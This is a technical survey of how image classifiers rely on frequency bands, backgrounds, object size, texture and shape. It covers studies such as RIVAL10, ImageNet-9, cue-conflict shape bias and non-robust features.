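Critical-band masking measures which frequencies matter by adding noise to them. Psychologists first used it to study hearing and later how people read letters. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) used it to test 14 people and 76 networks on sorting the same kind of pictures into 16 categories.

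They converted the pictures to grey, reduced their contrast to 20%, and added noise confined to one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide. For each band, they found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. A low value means recognition is very sensitive to noise in that band. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven results and took its width at half height as the width of the "channel" used for recognition.

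The human channel was 1.00 octave wide. The network channels ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98, nearly the whole tested range, for a ResNet-50 trained against adversarial perturbations. Noise coarser or finer than the human channel therefore disrupted the networks but had little effect on people. The noise bands are too wide to measure a one-octave channel precisely, but that cannot explain such a large difference.

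Adversarial training widened the channel in the masking experiment, but in the CIFAR-10 heat maps of Yin and colleagues it made a network more stable at high frequencies. The low contrast of the images in the masking experiment may explain the difference, because adversarial training also reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on low-contrast images (77.0%, compared with 82.3% for ordinary training).

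Recognition can be sensitive to noise in a frequency band without relying much on information from that band, because noise can create false patterns even if the original picture has little useful information there. Subramanian and colleagues point out that, in people, adding noise to a band and removing the band from the picture give different results.

### Asking a model what it can see

Researchers can test multimodal models differently, by asking them questions about images. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave eight open models images containing only noise from a narrow frequency band and asked whether there was a pattern. They raised the contrast until the model answered "yes" half the time. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by this threshold, so a threshold of 0.02 gives a sensitivity of 50.

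People are most sensitive to patterns of about 4 to 6 cycles per degree of visual angle and less sensitive to coarser or finer ones. The correlation between a model's sensitivity curve and the human one ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, and no model matched both the shape and the height of the human curve. The models' answers about the same images also depended on which of 25 wordings the researchers used for the question. A threshold therefore reflects how the model responds to the wording as well as what it can detect.

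To connect detection with recognition, the researchers tested two InternVL3 models on an ordinary classification task. They either added noise in one frequency band or weakened that band, keeping the overall change in pixel values the same for every band. In both models, accuracy fell most in the band where contrast sensitivity was highest. Because both kinds of change gave the same result, it is more likely that these models use that band for recognition. But the researchers tested only two models from one family, both chosen because their sensitivity curves had a clear peak.

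### Common edits and foundation models

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* measures how far an edit to an image moves a model's features, whereas the tests so far count wrong answers or "yes" answers. This measurement requires no labels. The study covers four versions of CLIP, two of DINOv2, and nine edits, including noise, blur, compression and brightness changes.

The models scale each picture's features so that their length as a vector is 1. For all the edited versions of a picture, together with the original, the study computes three measures:

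- **Cosine measure.** Take the smallest cosine similarity between any two versions, subtract it from 1, and halve the result.
- **Distance measure.** Take half the largest distance between any two versions. This is always the square root of the cosine measure.
- **Divergence radius.** Find the radius of the smallest ball that contains the vectors of all the versions.

All three measures are zero if the edit leaves the features unchanged. They differ when the features spread out. If three versions point 120 degrees apart in a plane, the cosine measure is 0.75, the distance measure is 0.87, and the radius reaches its maximum of 1.

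Among CLIP models, vision transformers had smaller radii than ResNets of similar size. Larger CLIP models generally had larger radii, while the larger DINOv2 model had smaller ones. Neither CLIP nor DINOv2 was consistently more stable. For models with the same architecture, the average radius under JPEG compression was 0.084 for CLIP and 0.038 for DINOv2, but under out-of-focus blur it was 0.108 for CLIP and 0.146 for DINOv2.

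The next table shows the drops in ImageNet accuracy in percentage points. On unchanged pictures, CLIP scored 68.4% zero-shot and DINOv2 scored 86.6% with a linear probe.

| Edit | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 |
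| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10 reduced accuracy less than blur did. The drops can't be compared directly with those on ImageNet-C, which uses different strengths. The two columns differ in classification method as well as model.

Movement in the features predicted the loss of accuracy well. Across the nine edits, the average accuracy drop correlated with the average cosine measure or radius at 0.89 to 0.94, for both models and two datasets. A linear formula fitted to half of the pictures also predicted, with small errors, a model's accuracy on edited versions of the other half. The pattern also held for estimating the distance of objects from the camera. Frost moved DINOv2's features the most and raised the typical error from 0.35 to 0.47, while noise raised it only to 0.37.

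Features can be stable without being useful. The study trained CLIP further to give compressed and uncompressed pictures similar features. When this training put no weight on preserving the model's original features, the radius fell to 0.01, but accuracy fell to 0.16%. With equal weight on both goals, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy stayed at 68.0%.

### Why frequency does not give location

Rodner, Simon and colleagues found in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* that even weak random noise greatly reduced accuracy at telling very similar categories apart, such as species of bird. A network could fail at this because the noise hid fine detail it relied on, and that detail could be small markings on the bird itself rather than part of its surroundings.

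The earlier example of two flat boundaries showed that ordinary Gaussian noise cannot distinguish a classifier that uses only the otter from one that uses only the water. Masking different bands does not help either. Suppose the gap between the first classifier's two highest logits is a weighted sum of the otter's pixel values, with weights $w$. Add random noise confined to a frequency band $B$, with variance $s^2$ for each wave. The resulting change in the gap has variance

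$$s^2 \sum_{f\in B} |\hat{w}(f)|^2,$$

where $\hat{w}(f)$ is the Fourier transform of the weights at frequency $f$. If the second classifier's weights form the same pattern over the water, $|\hat{w}(f)|$ is the same at every frequency, because moving a pattern changes the positions of its waves but not their strengths. If both classifiers also start with the same gap, noise in any band causes errors equally often in both.

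Better accuracy after noise training does not show that a network has learned more about objects. The network that Yin and colleagues trained with noise gained 25 percentage points of accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, but lost 10 on images with fog and 2 on clean images. If it had simply learned more about what objects look like, it should not have become so much worse at recognising them in fog. Removing high frequencies with a filter also improved accuracy in noise and blur, even though a filter cannot add knowledge of objects.

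Some of the gain from training on noise may come from something more specific than a shift in the frequencies a network uses. Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise both alter pixels independently and have broadly similar frequency content, but Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that training on one gave almost no protection against the other. The networks had apparently adapted to the way their training noise changes pixel values.

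By varying the frequency of noise spread evenly over a picture, an experimenter can get evidence of which frequencies a classifier relies on, but not of which part of the scene they come from.

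## Changing the object or the background alone

To test whether a classifier recognizes an otter by the animal or by the water around it, an experimenter can alter one and leave the other intact, using a mask that marks which pixels belong to the otter. In such experiments, most classifiers depend more on the object than on its surroundings. But replacing the background with an unrelated one typically lowers their accuracy by 6 to 20 percentage points, and by more when the object is small.

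### Noise on one region

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, introduced RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes. Hired workers outlined each object, along with parts such as wheels, wings and ears. The researchers then made two noisy versions of each test picture $x$. With a mask $m$ that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and Gaussian noise $n$, these are

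$$\tilde{x}_{\text{fg}} = \text{clip}(x + n \odot m), \qquad \tilde{x}_{\text{bg}} = \text{clip}\big(x + n \odot (1-m)\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The noise has the same standard deviation in both versions. The researchers used seven noise strengths, from 0.12 to 0.82.

Let $a_{\text{fg}}$ be a network's accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground) and $a_{\text{bg}}$ its accuracy with noise on the background. The accuracy drop for the object minus the drop for the background is $a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}$, because the clean accuracy cancels out. This difference is hard to compare between networks, since one that tolerates noise well loses little in either case. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) therefore divides it by the largest difference possible at the same average accuracy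 $\bar{a} = (a_{\text{fg}} + a_{\text{bg}})/2$:

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}.$$

If the average is 80%, the two accuracies can be at most 40 points apart, at 60% and 100%. If the average is 30%, they can be at most 60 points apart, at 0% and 60%. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that noise on the object does more harm. The accuracies in this example are invented:

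| Network (invented) | Noise on object | Noise on background | Average | Largest possible difference | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 80% | 40 points | 0.5 |
| B | 40% | 60% | 50% | 100 points | 0.2 |
| C | 97% | 99% | 98% | 4 points | 0.5 |

Networks A and B both lose 20 more points of accuracy from noise on the object than from noise on the background, but A has the higher score because its difference is half of the largest possible. Network C has the same score as A, although noise changes few of its answers. The score is therefore informative only alongside the average accuracy.

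Moayeri and colleagues froze each network they compared and trained a new final layer for the ten classes. All the networks exceeded 90% accuracy on clean pictures. On average, noise on the object reduced accuracy more than noise on the background, but RFS varied with the training method. ResNets trained to withstand adversarial perturbations had the lowest RFS, far below that of ordinary ResNets. SimCLR, a ResNet trained without labels to give two altered copies of a picture similar features, had the next lowest. CLIP's training also seemed to lower RFS, for both ResNets and vision transformers.

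In vision transformers, relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) rose as the noise got stronger, while in ResNets it stayed about the same. Transformers trained only on ImageNet, with heavily altered images, had much lower RFS than those trained on a larger dataset. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the alterations may be responsible, but the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the extra data.

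The effect also depended on the class. For ships and birds, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the object, although this was less true of ordinary vision transformers. Heat maps of the regions that most influenced the output highlighted water and coasts in some ship pictures and twigs and branches in some bird pictures.

Noise can introduce false patterns that mislead a classifier, so the researchers also replaced the whole background with flat grey. The adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR again lost the most accuracy. Similar results from two such different changes make it more likely that these networks depend on the background.

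In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-v1.6, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, whether a picture contained a named object. They used 1,000 picture-object pairs, and the object was present in every one. They added noise either to the whole picture or only to the rectangle around the object, and recorded the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

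| Gaussian noise level | 0 | 200 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Object only | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

At noise level 800, the probability of "yes" was four times as high when the surroundings were clean as when the whole image was noisy. Fedzechkina and colleagues attribute this to context, since a street makes a traffic light likely even when the light itself is unrecognisable. They saw a weaker effect in two other models. At levels up to 500, however, noise on the object alone did slightly more harm than noise everywhere.

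All the pictures in this comparison contained the object, so a higher probability of "yes" could mean either that the model recognised the object or that it guessed from the scene. Noise over the whole picture may also make a model more likely to answer "no" to any question. Repeating the comparison with pictures that do not contain the object would help separate these explanations.

### Swapping the background

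Replacing the background with one from another photograph gives the classifier evidence for a different answer while leaving the object intact. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built ImageNet-9 for this purpose. It groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test pictures in each. A program cut out the objects, and the researchers removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. They then pasted each object onto two kinds of background, one from another picture of the same class and one from a picture of a randomly chosen class. Their measure is

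$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{same class}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random class}}.$$

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled 96.2% of the original pictures correctly, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Its background gap, the difference between the last two figures, was therefore 6.0 points. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 20 points from the original pictures, but same-class backgrounds also lowered it by about 14. That 14-point loss comes from cutting and pasting, or from details of the original scene that another picture of the same class does not share.

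The gap ranged from about 8 to 14 points for other ImageNet networks. Networks trained only on the nine broad classes had larger gaps, from about 13 to 22 points. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Training with more specific classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding training pictures hardly changed it. Training against adversarial perturbations did not help either, which fits the low RFS of such networks.

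The researchers also searched for the most harmful backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. One insect background did this for about half of the non-insect objects.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) still uses this design. It pairs two versions of each picture in which the object's pixels, position and size are the same and only the background differs.

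For their comparison of 326 models, Hesse and colleagues adapted it into an object-focus score, based on how much accuracy a model loses when objects appear on backgrounds from other classes. Models trained without labels and then given only a new final layer for ImageNet, such as DINOv2, had lower object focus than comparable models trained with labels. Training all the weights further on ImageNet instead improved most of the qualities the study measured, and larger training sets improved nearly all of them.

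The low object focus was surprising because, in earlier work, the attention maps of transformers trained without labels closely followed the outlines of objects. These maps show which patches a transformer draws information from. Similarly, Moayeri and colleagues' heat maps overlapped with the objects about equally well in all the networks, despite large differences in RFS. A map that highlights an object is therefore weak evidence that the label depends on that object.

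Hesse and colleagues describe object focus as the share of decisions based on the foreground, but warn that their scores are only proxies. Pictures contain redundant evidence, so an accuracy loss of 6 points does not mean that the other 94% of decisions rest on the object alone.

### Increasingly unrelated backgrounds

A random background may suit an object almost perfectly or not at all. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how accuracy changes between these extremes in 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They first tested the object and the background separately. With the object on a plain black, white or patterned background, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original pictures. When a program removed the object and filled the hole with plausible scenery, six representative models still named the missing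 object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes.

About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one. If the backgrounds had carried no information about the object, that share would have been 2.9%. A background such as a river therefore makes some labels much more likely than others, even though it seldom identifies the exact species.

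To grade the mismatch between objects and backgrounds, Bersch and colleagues used the final layers of ten trained classifiers. Each class $i$ has a vector of weights $u_i$ in such a layer, and classes that a network finds similar tend to have vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two classes is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert},$$

averaged over the ten classifiers after adjusting for differences in scale. For each background, the researchers ranked all other classes by their distance from the class of the object that had originally been there. They then pasted in objects from across the whole ranking, which produced 953,862 pictures.

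Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew. Between the 25 nearest classes and the 25 furthest, it dropped by 14.5 points on average, and by 9 to 19 points in individual models. The distances come from classifiers, but the result does not seem merely to reflect how those classifiers work, because the average drop was still 13.3 points in families of models that had not contributed to the distances.

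The result depends on how unrelatedness is measured. When Bersch and colleagues used distances from a dictionary-like hierarchy of words, accuracy fell and then rose again. The steady decline therefore applies to classes that networks distinguish easily, which people may not consider the most different. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy rose with distance instead. These were more often streets, rooms and other human surroundings, while natural scenes reduced accuracy the most. The researchers suggest that this is because people expect fewer kinds of object in natural scenes, but they did not test this explanation.

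Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested whether different classifiers have low accuracy on the same combinations of object and background. Li used eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO, a large collection of photographs with outlined objects. A pairing gives each kind of object a different background, so there are 40,320 possible pairings. Li split 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves and used one half to find the pairing with the lowest accuracy. That pairing included aeroplanes on buildings, trucks on the sea, cats on grass and dogs on the sky.

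Li then tested the other half on new photographs. Average accuracy across 14 classifiers was 50.3% over random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing. Li excluded classifiers whose accuracy changed noticeably after pasting alone. The hardest pairing contains the same objects and backgrounds as the random ones, so the loss of 6.6 points must come from how they are combined. On a further set of new photographs, the loss was 7.1 points.

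Two combinations account for much of this loss. Classifiers were about 23 points less accurate on aeroplanes against buildings than on aeroplanes against random backgrounds, and trucks on the sea gave the next largest loss. After Li removed aeroplanes, trucks and both backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, too little to meet the study's criterion.

In the first set of photographs, the effect of the background depended strongly on the object. Replacing a plain grey background with a building lowered accuracy on aeroplanes by 51 points, while replacing it with clouds lowered accuracy by only 4. No background lowered accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. The harmful combinations are not always rare, since buildings appear in 37% of COCO's aeroplane pictures.

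The weakest classifiers generally lost the most. Among the half of the classifiers that were not used to choose the pairing, the 15 trained only on ImageNet lost 7.2 points on the new photographs, while the five trained on additional data lost 4.6. Better training thus seems to reduce the background's influence without removing it.

### Object size and position

Objects in ImageNet are mostly centred, and the rectangles drawn around them fill about half of the picture on average. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested what happens when the objects are smaller or off-centre. They cut out the rectangle around each object, resized it, and placed it in the centre or the top right corner of a background 224 pixels wide. The background was either the object's own, with the hole filled in, or one from another picture. The table gives accuracy for objects in the centre.

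| Object width | Share of picture | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, random background | Vision transformer, own background | Vision transformer, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 25% | 65.9% | 46.6% | 71.3% | 46.4% |
| 84 pixels | 14% | 56.5% | 28.4% | 63.7% | 28.6% |
| 56 pixels | 6% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 44.8% | 7.2% |

When the background changed, ResNet-50 kept about 70% of its accuracy on the largest objects but less than a quarter on the smallest. The vision transformer was more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures (81.9%, compared with 76.1%) but no better on small objects with random backgrounds.

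Position mattered much less than size. For the smallest objects on their own backgrounds, moving the object to the corner lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 38.6% to 32.5%. For the largest objects on random backgrounds, the move did not change accuracy. Azulay and Weiss's explanation predicts low accuracy for a small terrier in a corner, and these results suggest that the terrier's size would lower accuracy more than its position would.

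The loss of accuracy for small objects has at least two causes. Shrinking an object removes detail, which lowers accuracy on any background. The background also affects accuracy. The tests on backgrounds alone showed that a network can be right about an object on its own background without recognising the object. Some of the correct answers in the "own background" columns may have been reached this way. If so, the difference between the columns partly reflects help from the object's own background, as well as harm from other backgrounds.

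A network's overall accuracy can improve while this weakness gets worse. Fatima and colleagues compared the ordinary ResNet-50 with a version trained on more heavily altered pictures. The second version was more accurate on ordinary pictures (80.3% versus 76.1%) but less accurate on the largest objects when they were placed in the corner of a random background (36.4% versus 46.6%).

### Edges, area and outlines

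Pasting an object leaves an artificial edge and often a mismatch in lighting. Xiao and colleagues paste the object in both conditions, so the edges should cancel out in the background gap. Li also pasted every object back into its own photograph and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800 as a result. This removed 6 of the 20 classifiers in the test on new photographs. Blurring the edge of the object, or trimming one pixel from it, changed the loss on the hardest pairing by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

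Bersch and colleagues instead adjusted statistically for the size and position of each object, and for the fact that some backgrounds and cut-outs are harder than others. The average decline shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points but remained in all 35 models. Adjusting further for brightness and colour differences along the edges had almost no effect. Edges therefore lower accuracy in general but do not explain why some backgrounds lower it more than others.

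Noise with the same standard deviation has a larger L2 norm on a large background than on a small object, which could exaggerate the effect of the background. Moayeri and colleagues repeated their experiment with equal L2 norms, which makes the noise per pixel stronger on the smaller region, and found nearly the same pattern. Because the two versions are biased in opposite directions, the difference in region size is unlikely to explain the pattern.

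Masks can also reveal information about the objects they hide. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures of their nine classes, then tested it on pictures with the objects blacked out. It was right 55.8% of the time when the black area followed the object's exact outline, but only 34.0% when it was a rectangle. Even a rectangle reveals some information, because its size indicates how large the object was. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds was right on about 23% of pictures with a rectangle blacked out, compared with 11% for guessing.

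The same problem may affect RFS. Adding noise only to an otter leaves its outline visible, and a network that recognises outlines could still name it. Its RFS would then be too low, because the outline is a feature of the object. This might be true of adversarially trained networks, since Hesse and colleagues found that they rely more on shape than ordinary networks do. But it cannot fully explain their low RFS, because they also lost the most accuracy on grey backgrounds, where the object was complete.

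Filling the hole with scenery avoids the visible outline but may introduce other clues. Xiao and colleagues decided against programs that learn to fill holes, because such a program might put an insect into a gap in a flower. They covered the hole with repeated strips of the background instead, and ImageNet networks were then right on only 12% to 21% of pictures, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Bersch and colleagues did use a learned program, but a person supervised it and rejected poor results. Clues left by the filling could still have contributed to their 13.3% for backgrounds alone. The repeated strips used by Xiao and colleagues have the opposite weakness, because they destroy much of the scene.

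### When the surroundings decide the label

Using the background can be reasonable. People also use context, especially when an object is blurred or partly hidden, and a brown shape is more likely to be an otter in a river than on a sofa. Relying on context becomes a fault when it overrides clear evidence from the object. A background gap does not isolate this fault, because it also includes pictures in which the object alone was too unclear to identify.

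Training a classifier on objects with random backgrounds tests whether it needs the background. When Xiao and colleagues did this, the background gap disappeared, but accuracy on ordinary pictures was 73.2%, compared with 86.0% for a network trained on the originals. A network trained on objects pasted onto backgrounds of the right class reached only 75.0%, so most of the loss came from training on pasted pictures, and the lack of useful backgrounds accounted for only about 2 points. In this task, at least, the object contained nearly all the information necessary for classification, and ordinary training used the background because it was available.

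Some errors occur even though part of the network has identified the object. Bersch and colleagues applied the final layer of a standard vision transformer to each image patch separately, giving every patch a label. In some of the pictures the transformer misclassified, many patches had the correct label. The correct class was among the transformer's five highest-scoring classes in 98.7% of these cases, typically in second place.

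The researchers then tried a rule that replaced the top class with the runner-up when the two scores were close, the patches supporting the runner-up were closer together, and the classes were not too similar. The rule corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, but the gain may be smaller on other pictures because the researchers chose the rule's settings on the same ones. The rule would not remove most of the harm from unrelated backgrounds, because most of the additional errors occurred in pictures where few patches had identified the object.

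When an object is large and clear, the label usually depends mainly on the object. Models lose 12 to 16 points without a natural background, partly because the altered pictures look strange. The background is most likely to decide the label when the object is small or heavily degraded, and for classes such as aeroplanes that some backgrounds affect far more than others. Newer models and larger training sets have reduced this influence, but Bersch and colleagues still found it in all 35 models they tested in 2026. A classifier that passes these tests may still rely on the texture of an otter's fur rather than the otter's shape, since both lie inside the mask.

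## Texture, shape and patterns people cannot see

Researchers have tested whether classifiers rely more on an object's shape or on its surface by giving one object the texture of another, or by removing shape, texture or colour from ordinary pictures. They have also found that networks can learn from patterns too faint for people to notice, and sometimes ignore changes that people find obvious.

### Setting shape against texture

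In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as elephant skin or rows of similar bottles. They define shape as the contours that describe an object's form, including those inside its outline. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, to make 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

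Four ImageNet networks had correctly classified all the object and texture pictures used in these mixtures. So if one of these networks called the mixed picture an elephant, this was not because it couldn't recognise the cat in the original picture.

Ten people and the four networks sorted the mixed pictures into 16 categories. The instructions told people that there was no right or wrong answer. The measure is

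$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape or the texture}}.$$

Suppose a network gives 200 answers that match the shape, 600 that match the texture and 480 that match neither. Its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%, because the calculation leaves out the 480 answers that match neither. The score therefore does not measure how often a network recognises either cue. This matters because many of the mixed pictures were hard for both people and networks.

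People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks had shape biases of 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16), so all four classified images by texture more often than by shape.

The convolutional design does not force networks to prefer texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary pictures. A network trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on the ordinary one reached 76.7%.

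Training on ordinary ImageNet pictures does little to make a network learn overall shape. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, with no way to use their arrangement, had the correct class among its five highest-scoring classes for 70.0% of ordinary pictures. The same design, trained and tested on the repainted pictures, did so for 10.0%.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises several objections to the cue-conflict test. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour along with the texture, so a boat painted in "chair" texture may contain recognisable parts of chairs. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture fills more of the picture than the shape does. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the categories as silhouettes, which may have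 biased them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues therefore removed cues from 800 ordinary pictures in 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them, using a 3 × 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid for the shape of smaller parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people saw the pictures for 0.2 seconds each and answered by clicking on words instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the unaltered ones.

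| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on the shape of small parts, not on texture. Modern training greatly reduced this dependence without changing the architecture, and CLIP's results were closest to people's.

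However, the treatments differed in strength. By the researchers' measures, a filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares. Shuffling may therefore have caused the greater loss partly because it altered the images more and in a stranger way.

Comparing people and networks on the same alteration avoids the problem that different alterations vary in strength. When pictures were smoothed, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%. This fits the older claim that such networks depend on texture more than people do, although smoothed pictures may simply be less familiar to the network.

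The features a classifier relies on also depend on the subject of the pictures. ResNet-50s trained on satellite pictures lost a lot of accuracy when texture was reduced, and those trained on medical pictures usually lost a lot when colour was removed. Fields and housing estates have few distinctive outlines, and the colour of a tissue sample can be part of the diagnosis.

### Why the two tests can disagree

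Putting two cues in conflict tests which one a network weights more, while removing a cue tests whether the remaining cues are enough to classify the image. Suppose a network adds up evidence from shape and texture. An ordinary cat picture gives "cat" 2 points for shape and 3 for texture, and no other class gets more than 1 point. In a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin, "elephant" wins by 3 points to 2. If an experimenter instead removes the texture from the ordinary picture, "cat" still wins by 2 points to 1. If every picture followed this pattern, the network's shape bias would be 0%, but removing texture would not reduce its accuracy.

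Conversely, a network might follow shape whenever it conflicts with texture and still need texture to tell a zebra from a horse. Sixteen broad categories contain few such pairs, so testing on them could understate the importance of texture. Burgert and colleagues also tested networks on narrower classes, including kinds of flower and breeds of pet, and smoothing the images still did little harm.

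The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Both papers find that training can change which cues a convolutional network uses. The cue-conflict test is good evidence that an ordinary ImageNet network often relies on texture when texture and shape conflict, though the mixed pictures contain more texture than shape. The removal test is good evidence that such a network can often do without much of the fine texture but needs small parts to stay intact. Neither test separates the object from its background, because shuffling and smoothing alter the whole picture.

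### Training on labels that look wrong

People can see textures and small parts, even if they give them less weight. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks also learn from patterns that people cannot see. Such patterns would be useful but non-robust features, which help predict the label until a small adversarial change makes them misleading.

To find out whether real pictures contain such features, the researchers built a training set in which little else could help:

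1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture $x$, such as a dog, they chose a new class $t$, such as "cat".
3. They searched for a slightly changed picture that the network would label $t$. With $L(x', t)$ as the network's error when the label is $t$, and $\epsilon$ as the largest change allowed, the new picture is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \epsilon} L(x', t).$$

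4. They labelled the changed picture "cat" and trained a new network, from scratch, on pictures and labels of this kind.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, the pictures in the new training set look mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. If the small changes had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second network should have learned nothing about real cats from this set. The table gives the second network's accuracy on normal test pictures. Random guessing would score about 11% on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, and 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

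| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. In that training set, every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "ship". A network that learned from visible shapes would label a normal dog "cat" and get almost every test picture wrong. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the faint changes, even though visible features predicted the training labels just as consistently.

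Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set intended to contain only robust features. For each original training picture, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until the two produced matching late-layer features in an adversarially trained network. A network trained on this set in the ordinary way was fairly accurate and resisted small attacks. When they matched the features of an ordinary network instead, the network trained on those pictures was accurate but had almost no resistance. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on which features the training pictures contain.

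This account also explains why a perturbation designed for one network often misleads another. Two networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn similar predictive patterns, whereas separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug, as the online essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the set with fixed relabelling, which was built from a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often misled the architectures that had learned most from this set.

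### Objections and later tests

A perturbation that pushes a dog picture towards "cat" could add a trace of a cat's shape, too faint for people to notice but regular enough for a network to learn from when the labels are otherwise random. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* with a linear classifier restricted to robust features. Trained on the random-label set, it scored 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 pictures, so robust features can explain part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that matches the figure for Restricted ImageNet.) Trained on the set with fixed relabelling, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance. Goh therefore found no sign that robust features had leaked into that set, and considers it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the network's result on it.

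Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some damaging changes exploit flaws specific to a single network. The search pushed a picture towards the wrong class for one network while keeping the answers of ten others correct. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the resulting pictures misled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Pictures produced by a standard search misled the two networks 99.6% and 52.1% of the time, respectively.

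Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed relabelling. A network trained on the special perturbations gave the correct label for 2.5% of normal test pictures and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned to match visible objects to the wrong labels. A network trained on perturbations from the standard search gave the correct label for 23.7% and the shifted label for 40.4%, so it had learned from both the faint changes and the visible objects.

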